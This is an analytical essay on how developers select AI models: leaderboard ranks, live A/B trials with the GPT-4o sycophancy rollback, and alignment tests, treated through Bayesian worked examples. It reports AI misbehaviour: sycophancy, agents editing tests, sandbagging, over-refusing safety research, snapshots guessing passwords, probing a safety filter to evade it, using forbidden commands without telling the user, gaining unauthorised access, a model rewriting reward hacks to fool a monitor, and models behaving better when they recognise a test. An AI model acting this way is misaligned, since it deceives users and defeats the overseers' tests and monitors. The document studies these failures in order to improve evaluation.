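Arena now gives each model a *raw rank*, its place by rating, and a *rank spread*, the range from its best possible rank to its worst. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above this model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of this model's interval. If two models' intervals lie wholly above this model's and five others overlap it, the spread runs from third to eighth. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied, much like the tiers in the last section. The spread accounts for luck in the votes that Arena counted, but not for the private variants that a buyer never sees.

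Arena's *Product Changelog* describes two features added in July 2026: AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models trained on millions of past votes, and a ranking that takes factual accuracy into account. Arena presents AutoEval scores as a stopgap while human votes accumulate. A buyer looking at a new model should therefore check whether its score comes from human votes or AutoEvals. AutoEval scores are easier to optimise for, because a developer with similar training data could build a similar scorer.

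Arena also has a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. This leaderboard uses records of behaviour as well as votes, and the *Leaderboard Changelog* shows how much the scores depend on definitions. Until 30 September 2026, the "steerability" score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and one that was right the first time got no credit. Arena now judges every turn it can. On 8 October it added an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and false claims to have finished work.

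### What a buyer can infer, and what to ask

A high rating with a narrow interval, based mostly on votes cast after release, is good evidence that Arena voters like a model's answers, but its lead over other models may still be small. A model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of battles against the model below it, a difference a buyer would hardly notice in daily use. The insurer can reasonably use the rankings to pick six models to test, but should choose among them by testing them on its own questions.

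The insurer also needs to know which configuration Arena tested. Many entries include a reasoning setting, such as "high" or "max", and some include the software around the model. Providers may also choose the system prompt. Arena requires access to a listed model for only 30 days after launch, while the insurer's contract may run for three years.

The insurer could put these questions to the vendor:

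- How many variants did you test on Arena before this release, and how did the others score?
- Is the model in our contract identical to the ranked one, including its system prompt and reasoning setting, and will you tell us before you change it?
- Did you train on Arena conversations, or on a scorer built from its votes?
- On which of your other tests did a rejected variant beat the one you released?

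The vendor may refuse to answer the first question, and no rule requires it to answer. The last question is probably the most useful, because the answer shows what the vendor gave up to get its rank. If the rejected variant was better at reading long contracts, the insurer can ask whether that variant is still available.

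## Choosing by user ratings and live A/B tests

Arena's voters compare two answers and may never use either model again. A developer with a popular product can instead test a candidate model on its own users, with their real questions, for days or weeks. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The trial went well, but OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

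### How a live trial works

An A/B test randomly assigns each user to the candidate or the incumbent, and the user normally stays on that version throughout. The two groups should therefore be alike in everything else, so if their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. Comparing this month with last month couldn't show that, because a school holiday or a rival's launch might also have changed how people behave.

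The developer usually compares the groups on a few measures:

- A *thumbs-up or thumbs-down* takes one click, but many people never click, so the figure describes only those who do.
- A *side-by-side preference* works like an Arena vote. It reveals small differences, but the user judges only a single answer.
- *Return visits*, or *retention*, is the share of users who come back the next day or week. It covers people who never rate anything, but it doesn't show why they came back. The last answer may have been right, or so unclear that they had to ask again, or they may simply enjoy the company.

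The length of the trial limits what it can measure. A thumbs-up arrives within seconds, but it takes a week to learn whether a user came back that week, and the results of bad advice about a marriage may take a year to appear. Every extra week delays the release, so developers have a reason to stop early. OpenAI wrote only that a small number of users took part in the April trial, and did not say how long it lasted.

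### Harms that a trial can miss

Some harms build up slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, mostly about unwise things they were considering or had done. The title gives the main finding, which a rating after the first conversation could hardly have revealed. Return visits might even have made the sycophantic AI look better, because someone who finds friends more tiring may talk to the chatbot more.

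Other harms are rare, or pleasant at the time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, make their moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users did afterwards. They also note that some people may want to hand over their decisions.

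A larger trial can fix some problems but not others. Suppose a company gives 5,000 users a new version of its chatbot, while another 5,000 keep the old one. The new version raises the share of users who return the following week from 50% to 51%, but it also seriously harms one user in a thousand.

The difference between the two return rates has a standard error of

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 5,000 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 5,000) = 0.01,

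or one percentage point. The true gain is therefore only one standard error, and the trial will find it statistically significant about 17% of the time. A team that simply adopts the version with the higher figure will still choose the new one 84% of the time.

The company should expect five harmed users in the new group. If it records every case and the old version harms nobody, it would need at least six cases for a p-value below 0.05, and the chance of that is 38%. If two users in a thousand would have had a similar crisis anyway, the expected numbers are 15 in the new group and 10 in the old, and the chance of a significant result falls below one in five.

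With about 40,000 users in each group, the trial would detect the gain in return visits 80% of the time. It would detect the harm about as often, even against that background of other crises, but only if someone counted the cases. The usual measures don't include them, and a harmed user who comes back every day adds to the apparent gain. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so one user in a thousand was 500,000 people, and OpenAI could easily have run a trial of this size.

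### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in training. In its early assessment, OpenAI wrote that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory of past conversations also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

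The offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the model on the basis of the favourable evaluations and A/B results. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy.

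The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured thumbs-ups, and training had already rewarded answers that get them. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not whether users were rewarding accuracy or flattery.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

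### What employees told the *New York Times*

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. It reports that engineers chose the update by making many versions of GPT-4o, keeping the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and testing those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

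The objection came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. This fits poorly with OpenAI's statement that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the three employees are right, the company released HH after testers had identified the problem. In both accounts, good results with users outweighed the testers' doubts.

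Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the newspaper reports, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure. It also reports that a memo from October 2025 gave a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Turley linked to the memo in a message declaring a "Code Orange". Four employees told the newspaper about the message, and a later memo by chief executive Sam Altman confirms the alert, according to Jacobs, in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT*. ChatGPT missed another target, one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

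Withdrawing the update did not completely remove the sycophancy. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. The company kept GG because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. An A/B test compares a candidate only with the current version, so if each update is slightly more flattering than the last, every trial can look acceptable while the product gets steadily worse. Comparing candidates with a fixed older version or standard would reveal the drift.

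### Keeping users and helping them

The episode suggests a more general worry. A company that tests dozens of updates a year and adopts only those that raise return visits is selecting for whatever brings people back. Making the model more useful can do this, but it is difficult. It may be easier to make the model agree with users, end every answer with another question, avoid saying "I don't know" or encourage people to treat it as a friend. The model can acquire these behaviours without anyone planning them.

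A simple model shows when the problem would be serious. Suppose five versions differ in how much their usefulness raises return visits, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and in how much their flattery and similar habits raise them, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the two effects are independent and the trial is large enough to ignore luck, the winner's expected lead over the average version is 1.16 × √(1² + 2²), or 2.6 points. Usefulness accounts for only a fifth of the variance, so about 0.5 points of that lead come from usefulness and 2.1 from the other habits. Earlier selection can make this worse, because if all the finalists have already scored well on intelligence, they probably differ little in usefulness, and these habits are more likely to decide the winner.

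However, a single A/B test supplies only about one bit of selection, because it decides only whether to adopt the update. Choosing one of eight versions supplies at most three bits. So even someone who accepts the argument can doubt that such tests have shaped models much so far. Training can use vastly more information from users. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, *Wall Street Journal*, 2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4o on preferences from head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day. People involved in the training said that early versions relying heavily on these signals hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe.

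The argument depends on people sometimes preferring a model that serves them less well, and several studies suggest they do. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science*, led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, which tested 11 models and ran experiments with 2,405 people. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One sycophantic exchange made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or repair a conflict, yet they preferred the sycophantic models. Co-author Cinoo Lee explained in WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) that a more neutral tone made no difference. Removing the gushing language may therefore leave most of the problem in place.

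The harm may be smaller in ordinary tasks. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people chatbots with different instructions. Users rated the sycophantic chatbots higher for respect and satisfaction than an objective one, although the sycophantic ones were much less accurate when users pushed back in conversation. But they found no detectable difference in the quality of the users' finished writing or in how often users changed their opinions, so choosing a chatbot by approval might have done these users little harm.

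Heavy use is an equally doubtful sign of success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them. The researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but OpenAI didn't act on the idea for months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough.

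OpenAI's later releases give mixed evidence for the argument. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less flattering than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI soon announced that it was making the model "warmer and friendlier", and in October Turley wrote that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees who described his message. Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* reports that in December Altman called for "better use of user signals" and for a place at the top of Arena's leaderboard. We would expect all this if the argument were right. But OpenAI did release the less flattering model. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it also introduced a default model that OpenAI says asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions in casual conversations, which suggests that the company doesn't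 care only about keeping people talking.

The company's goals have since changed again. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to put near-term revenue ahead of "proxy metrics" such as weekly users. This could favor either more accurate models or more engaging ones, because business customers pay for correct work, while advertising income tends to grow with the time people spend in the product.

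None of this tests the argument directly. To do that, a company would have to run a long series of trials and publish return visits and a separate measure of helpfulness for every version, including those it rejected.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised several changes in its two posts of April and May 2025. The table gives their status as far as public evidence shows.

| Promise | Status by late 2026 |
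|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Carried out |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Carried out at least in part |
| Test more fully whether models follow its published rules of behaviour | Carried out in part |
| Let users choose among several personalities | Carried out |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Carried out in part |
| Block launches over bad behaviour, even if A/B results look good | Not established for sycophancy or personality |
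| Add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | Not established |
| Give expert spot checks more weight | Not established |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in user feedback | Not established |

The best evidence concerns sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's fast model 0.052 on a fixed set of conversations, where lower is better. OpenAI also checked a random sample of answers from early A/B tests and found sycophancy 69% less common in answers to free users and 75% less common in answers to paying users. This improves on the April procedure because OpenAI measured sycophancy directly instead of relying on whether users liked the answers.

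The offline gain warrants some caution because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. The model may have partly learned what the scorer penalises, which is the stronger form of Goodhart's law. Outside evidence supports the direction of the change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an independent audit, found that ChatGPT pushed back more and was less sycophantic with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Later models seem to have improved further. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* cites university research that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and work by the non-profit laboratory Transluce that found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs.

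OpenAI has also extended its tests to conversations with people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update that reduced undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. According to Dataconomy (2025), OpenAI said the selectable personalities introduced with GPT-5 all met its internal standard for sycophancy.

OpenAI's communication has improved too. In its August 2025 notice about a warmer GPT-5, which a user quotes in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI described the changes as subtle and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. But the quoted notice lists no known limitations, and outsiders can't count the updates OpenAI never announced.

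OpenAI said it would stop a launch based on its testers' judgment even when users liked the model. This is its most important promise and the hardest to check. No public account shows that it has stopped a launch over flattery or tone, and the releases it is known to have withheld, discussed later, were withheld for other reasons.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. About 0.1% of users, or 100,000 people by Fortune's (2026) estimate, still chose it every day, and some of them complained that the newer model didn't understand them as well. In an A/B test, those users would probably have picked GPT-4o again.

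## Accepting or rejecting candidates on an alignment test

User ratings can't show how a model acts when nobody is checking. If a coding agent can't fix a program, it might change the program's tests so that they pass, and a user who sees only the passing tests may well give it a thumbs-up. *Alignment tests* check for such behaviour by putting a model in situations where it could gain by going against its developers' intentions. A model is *aligned* if it reliably acts as its developers intend, and *misaligned* otherwise.

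A developer whose candidate fails can discard it and train another, or train the same candidate until it passes. Both approaches use the test as a target, which can make it a less reliable measure (Goodhart's law). In 2025 alignment researchers debated an argument that discarding failed candidates damages the test's reliability much less than training them to pass.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer has a long list of training methods, and 10% of the models they produce are aligned. Its alignment test is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model. The developer picks a method at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer throws it away and picks another method. For every 100 models, it can expect these results:

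| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Misaligned | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so a pass raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 50%. The developer has to train about 5.6 models (100/18) for each one that passes.

The general formula is Bayes' rule, written in odds (the number of aligned models for each misaligned one):

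odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. In the example it is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, multiplies the odds by 9 again. A model that passes both tests has a 90% chance of being aligned, and the developer has to train about 11 models to get one that passes both.

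Suppose the developer instead penalizes models during training for failing the test. The example assumes that every misaligned model that fails is only a small change away from a misaligned model that passes. The coding agent might learn to stop tampering with tests in the kind of folder the alignment test uses, but keep cheating elsewhere. Training will probably produce this small change before it makes the agent honest in general. If every misaligned model learns to pass, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and a model that passes is aligned with probability 10%, the same as if there had been no test. Rejection avoids this because the developer uses the test only to choose which models to keep, not to change them.

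Rejecting models that fail an alignment test helps little if alignment is rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, a probability of about 2%. Getting above 50% would take seven such tests with independent errors. If 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones pass each test, the developer would have to train about 118 models on average to find one that passes all seven, which no company could afford with its largest models.

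### Candidates with a common fault

The calculation treats each new candidate as an independent draw. But real candidates are built by the same team from much the same data and ideas, so if one is misaligned, the next is more likely to be misaligned too.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that there is a 10% chance that all of the developer's methods produce aligned models and a 90% chance that none does, while the test still errs independently on each model. If the first candidate passes, it is aligned with probability 50%, as before. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the probability that the second is aligned is back at 10%. If the first two fail and the third passes, the probability that the third is aligned is 1.2%.

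A developer that keeps training models until one passes will eventually get a pass, whether or not its methods work. If the methods have a 10% chance of working, the released model is aligned 10% of the time, so testing hasn't improved the odds. In a milder case, the methods are equally likely to produce an aligned model 19% of the time or 1% of the time. The average is still 10%, but the released model is aligned about 38% of the time instead of 50%.

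The number of candidates that fail before one passes is therefore part of the evidence, and the developer should decide in advance how many failures it will accept before giving up on its methods. After each failure, it can also drop the method that produced the failed model, which is better than choosing again at random from the same list of methods. Dropping methods gives the test some influence over how later models are trained, but much less than a penalty during training would.

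### Tests that miss the same faults

The 90% figure for two tests depends on the second test catching nine tenths of the misaligned models that passed the first. If it catches only half of them, a model that passes both has a 64% chance of being aligned. If it catches only a tenth, the second test adds no information.

Two tests can easily miss the same problem. They may use the same judge model or similar scenarios, or the candidate may recognise both as tests. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They trained half on documents describing the behaviour and half on sample conversations, then trained each model, by one of two methods, not to confess. An automated investigator, run by Claude Haiku 4.5, tried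 to identify each model's hidden behaviour.

Different tools found different faults. The investigator identified excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 41 when it could also read reports from Petri, a program that tries out many prepared scenarios. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, Petri's reports lowered the number of successful runs from 60 to 37. A developer would have caught more faults by using both approaches than by using either alone.

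But most of the tools failed on the hardest models. Tools that worked well on models trained on documents gave only modest gains on models trained on conversations, and these gains mostly disappeared with the more effective training against confession. A developer that multiplied the likelihood ratios of several tools would be far too confident about such a model.

### Stopping at a pass or taking the top score

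In the original example, the developer releases the first model that passes. It might instead train twenty and release the one with the highest score. If a higher score always means a higher chance of alignment, this is an improvement.

Choosing the top score can also make things worse. Suppose that 3 of the 9 misaligned models that pass have learned what alignment tests measure, perhaps from training data that described similar tests, and get perfect scores. Aligned models never do, because they make occasional mistakes. The other models that pass score about the same, aligned or not. A developer that releases the first model that passes still gets an aligned one half the time. But if it tests twenty candidates and releases the top scorer, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, in which case it releases a misaligned model. Its chance of releasing an aligned model falls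 to about a third.

### Repairing a model until it passes

Training a large model costs a great deal, so a developer is more likely to repair a failing candidate than to discard it. The developer adds some training data, tests again, and repeats until the model passes. Although each repair is small and the test is never part of the training, this differs from rejection because the developer keeps whichever changes lead to a pass. The model can pass whether a change removes the fault or only hides it.

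In the example, 82 of the 100 models fail, and 81 of those are misaligned. Suppose the developer repairs all 82 until they pass, but the repairs remove the fault in only one in ten of the misaligned models. All 100 models now pass, but only about 18 are aligned. If the developer rejected the failures instead, half of the models that pass would be aligned. Repairing matches that proportion only if it removes the fault in about half of the repaired misaligned models. Developers will still be tempted to repair, because it produces a releasable model from every training run instead of one in 5.6.

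Anthropic's 2026 alignment risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes an experiment in which repeated attempts made bad behaviour harder to detect. Anthropic uses a monitor to search training records for *reward hacks*, tricks that earn a high reward without doing the task properly. The monitor caught about 90% of a set of known hacks often enough for them to count as a severe problem. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite records of reliably detected hacks to make them harder to spot. After a single attempt, detection rates fell by 1 to 60%, but every hack still counted as severe. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks no longer counted as severe. Anthropic calls this second condition unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. The model was also editing records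 rather than learning new behaviour, but the difference between one attempt and fifty is what we would expect from the argument.

### The case for training on some tests

A published objection to the argument is that no clear line separates training from testing. Ordinary training already rewards behavior associated with alignment, such as answering honestly and following instructions, and alignment tests often measure much the same behavior. OpenAI's sycophancy scores for GPT-5 are an example.

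By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model is aligned after it passes a test depend on the base rate and the likelihood ratio, and training on the test can change both. Suppose training lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3 but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%. A model that passes then has a 56% chance of being aligned, slightly better than the 50% if the developer uses the test only to reject models. If the likelihood ratio instead falls to 1.5, the chance is 39%, and the developer should have kept the test out of training.

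The reply also gives reasons why training on a test might raise the base rate. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake a pass, so behaving well may be its easiest way to pass, and habits formed then may last. Some tests do harm whether they are used to train models or to reject them. A test that marks models down for admitting mistakes would favour a dishonest model over an honest one with small faults. Its likelihood ratio is therefore below 1, and rejecting the models that fail it makes an accepted model less likely to be aligned.

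The reply is right that the difference is one of degree, but it is a large one. Keeping one model in 5.6 supplies about 2.5 bits of selection, whereas training can adjust a model after each of many thousands of answers. The reply is also right that training on a test is sometimes the better choice, but the developer then can't use that test to find out whether the base rate really rose. It needs at least one other test kept out of training.

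Anthropic describes an arrangement of this kind in its update on Mythos Preview. It doesn't train directly on its audits or on its monitoring of training and deployment. When one of these reveals a fault, developers build a small fixed test that reproduces it, try repairs against that test, and take the training data from a source separate from both. In one case, models were refusing too many requests to help with AI safety research. The developers traced this to an imbalance in other safety data, which had taught the models to refuse prompts written in a certain style. They corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests. They chose not to correct other behaviours, such as whistleblowing, because they hadn't studied the causes closely enough.

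Testing and training are not completely separate. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit results influence training indirectly, and that frequent changes in response to a test can have much the same effect as training on it. A technical error also let the software that computes rewards see Mythos Preview's private reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to keep incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, and Anthropic is unsure how much effect it had. The company still thinks there is a low risk that the model overfitted to its alignment tests, but outsiders can't check how often developers reused the same audits.

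### Measuring a test's error rates

All these calculations depend on how often misaligned models pass. A score of 97% on an alignment test measures how often one model behaved well in the test's scenarios, not how often the test classifies models correctly. To measure how often misaligned models pass, a developer would need many models that it knew to be misaligned, but a misaligned model that passes looks just like an aligned one that passes.

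The truth about a model may emerge eventually, but slowly. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's real systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic identified the incident only in August, because its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the batch that contained it.

Researchers plant faults in models and see whether a test finds them. In one early example, the planted fault made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and secure code when it gave 2023. Anthropic built a detector that uses the model's internal activity, and it distinguished the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts almost perfectly. The company left open whether the detector would work on deception that had developed naturally. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an automated auditor that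 found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A human auditor with an automated assistant examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones, and classified all five correctly. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to establish an error rate. An audit that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about one time in twenty, and an audit that wrongly flags half of all harmless models would still clear both harmless ones a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.

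*AuditBench* gives better estimates because it has more models and ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools. With chat alone, the investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which uses a second model to write varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, it reached 86.6%. The next table applies these rates to the original example, with a base rate of 10% and a test that wrongly fails 10% of aligned models.

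| Misaligned models that the test catches | Probability that a model that passes is aligned |
|---|---|
| 90% (original example) | 50% |
| 86.6% (best tool, easiest models) | 43% |
| 58.0% (best tool, all models) | 19% |
| 35.5% (chat only, all models) | 13% |

The false alarm rate in this table is an assumption. All 56 models had a planted fault and the investigator knew it, so the benchmark can't measure how often the investigator would wrongly report a fault in a sound model. The investigator also had ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success, whereas a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which, if any, was right. However, a more capable investigator than Haiku 4.5 might find more faults.

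Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Training on documents seems to leave traces that auditors can detect, while training a model not to confess makes it more secretive than most natural faults would. To get closer to a natural fault, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* taught a model about errors in the systems that score answers during training, then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model went on to exploit others it had never been rewarded for exploiting. A fault that spreads like this is a more realistic target than a fixed trick, but it was still planted deliberately.

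### Snapshots in Anthropic's system cards

A *system card* is the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's 2026 system cards describe tests on successive *snapshots*, its word for checkpoints, rather than on separately trained models. These snapshots share most of their training, so they are much more like the candidates with a common fault than like independent draws.

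Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results from the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. For the most serious risks, the company generally tests several snapshots and bases its decision on the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. The company also ran alignment tests throughout post-training. Unless the card notes an exception, these tests don't share prompts or detailed scenarios with the training.

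The card also reports faults in snapshots that Anthropic did not release. One intermediate snapshot, accidentally logged out of a service during a test, tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. When a safety filter wrongly blocked a snapshot's code, the snapshot ran its own copy of the filter to find and avoid what had triggered it. A near-final snapshot used a forbidden command to fetch a web page and didn't tell the user. The final model, Opus 5, may have the same tendencies, since Anthropic found that it got around restrictions about as often as Claude Mythos 5 did.

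Readers can't always tell which snapshot a result belongs to. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to check a draft of the alignment section against internal records. Mythos 5 flagged inconsistent references to snapshots, among other problems, and Anthropic says it revised the draft in response. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier card, the blogger thezvi quotes a check for *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on tests, that drew 1,000 transcripts from a pool including two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one. A clean result from that pool is weaker evidence about the final model than a clean result from 1,000 transcripts of that model alone.

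Outside testers may also get a different version of the model from the one that is released. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that the evaluation organisation METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version errs on the side of caution in a test of dangerous abilities, but not in an alignment test, because later training could have introduced a fault that the early version lacked.

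The process described in the cards is closer to repairing a model than to rejecting it. After early internal use of Mythos Preview revealed destructive actions and attempts to gain extra access, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised such behaviour. It designed the exercises to differ from its tests and didn't adjust them in response to test results, which should make it less likely that the model merely learned to pass the tests.

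Anthropic doesn't rely on the tests alone. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing experience with earlier models, deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, details of the training process and the alignment assessment. The first three kinds of evidence support a high base rate of aligned candidates. If 90% of candidates were aligned, a pass on the test in the original example would raise the probability that a candidate is aligned to almost 99%.

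But the experience with earlier models comes partly from similar tests, so a fault those tests miss would weaken both parts of the argument. Experience also counts for less when a new model differs greatly from earlier ones, and Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability was unusually large. In July the company rated the alignment risk from Opus 5 as very low. In September it rated the risk from its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as low rather than very low, and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The rating was still low for Mythos 5.2 in November, although Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that this model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did.

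## Candidates that behave better when they recognise a test

Claude Mythos 5.2 at least wrote that it suspected a test. If a candidate recognises a test without mentioning it and behaves better than it would in use, it gets a good score and the transcript contains no warning. A developer can unintentionally favour such candidates, even if the candidates don't plan to deceive anyone.

### How a test can select for them

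A candidate is *test-dependent* if it behaves well when it recognises a test but would misbehave in use. Ordinary training could produce one, because training exercises often resemble tests, with an invented company, a tidy task and an obvious temptation. Like the coding agent in the last section, the model may learn to behave well only in such settings. The alignment test then removes the candidates that misbehave during it and keeps the test-dependent ones.

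Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidates, and 20% of them would misbehave in use. Half of those recognise tests and behave well during them, so they always pass. The test catches 90% of the other half and passes 95% of sound candidates.

| | Candidates | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Misbehave in use and in tests | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Misbehave in use but behave in tests | 100 | 100 | 0 |
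| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 130 |

Of the 870 candidates that pass, 110 (about 13%) would still misbehave in use, compared with 20% of candidates before the test. About nine in ten of those 110 are the kind that the test cannot detect. A developer that believed its test caught 90% of all bad candidates would expect about 3% of those that pass to misbehave.

More testing of the same kind hardly helps. If the test caught 99% of the open misbehaviour rather than 90%, the share of passing candidates that misbehave would fall only to 12%. Adding a second test with independent errors instead would bring the share to 12.3%, and a third would raise it to 12.7%, because each test rejects 5% of the sound candidates and none of the test-dependent ones. Disguising the test helps more. If half of the test-dependent candidates no longer recognised it, the share would fall to about 8%.

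Rejecting the candidates that fail raises the share of test-dependent candidates slowly, from 10% before the test to 11.5% after it. Retraining the failures can raise it faster. If the developer retrained all of them until they passed, and half of the 90 bad ones learned to behave well only in tests, the share would reach 14.5%. Rejection alone would take about six rounds to reach that share, even if each new generation had the same mix as the candidates that passed the last round. All these proportions are invented, and the real share of test-dependent candidates could be zero or much higher.

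A model may also behave worse when it recognises a test. If it concludes that nothing in the simulation is real, it may take a reckless step that it would avoid in real use. Evaluators may then reject a sound candidate, but this error doesn't lead them to release a bad one.

### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

A model may be able to tell a test from real use, may say so in its answer or its reasoning, and may behave differently because it has recognised the test. Only a change in behaviour distorts the choice between candidates, because a candidate that recognises every test and behaves the same anyway gets an accurate score.

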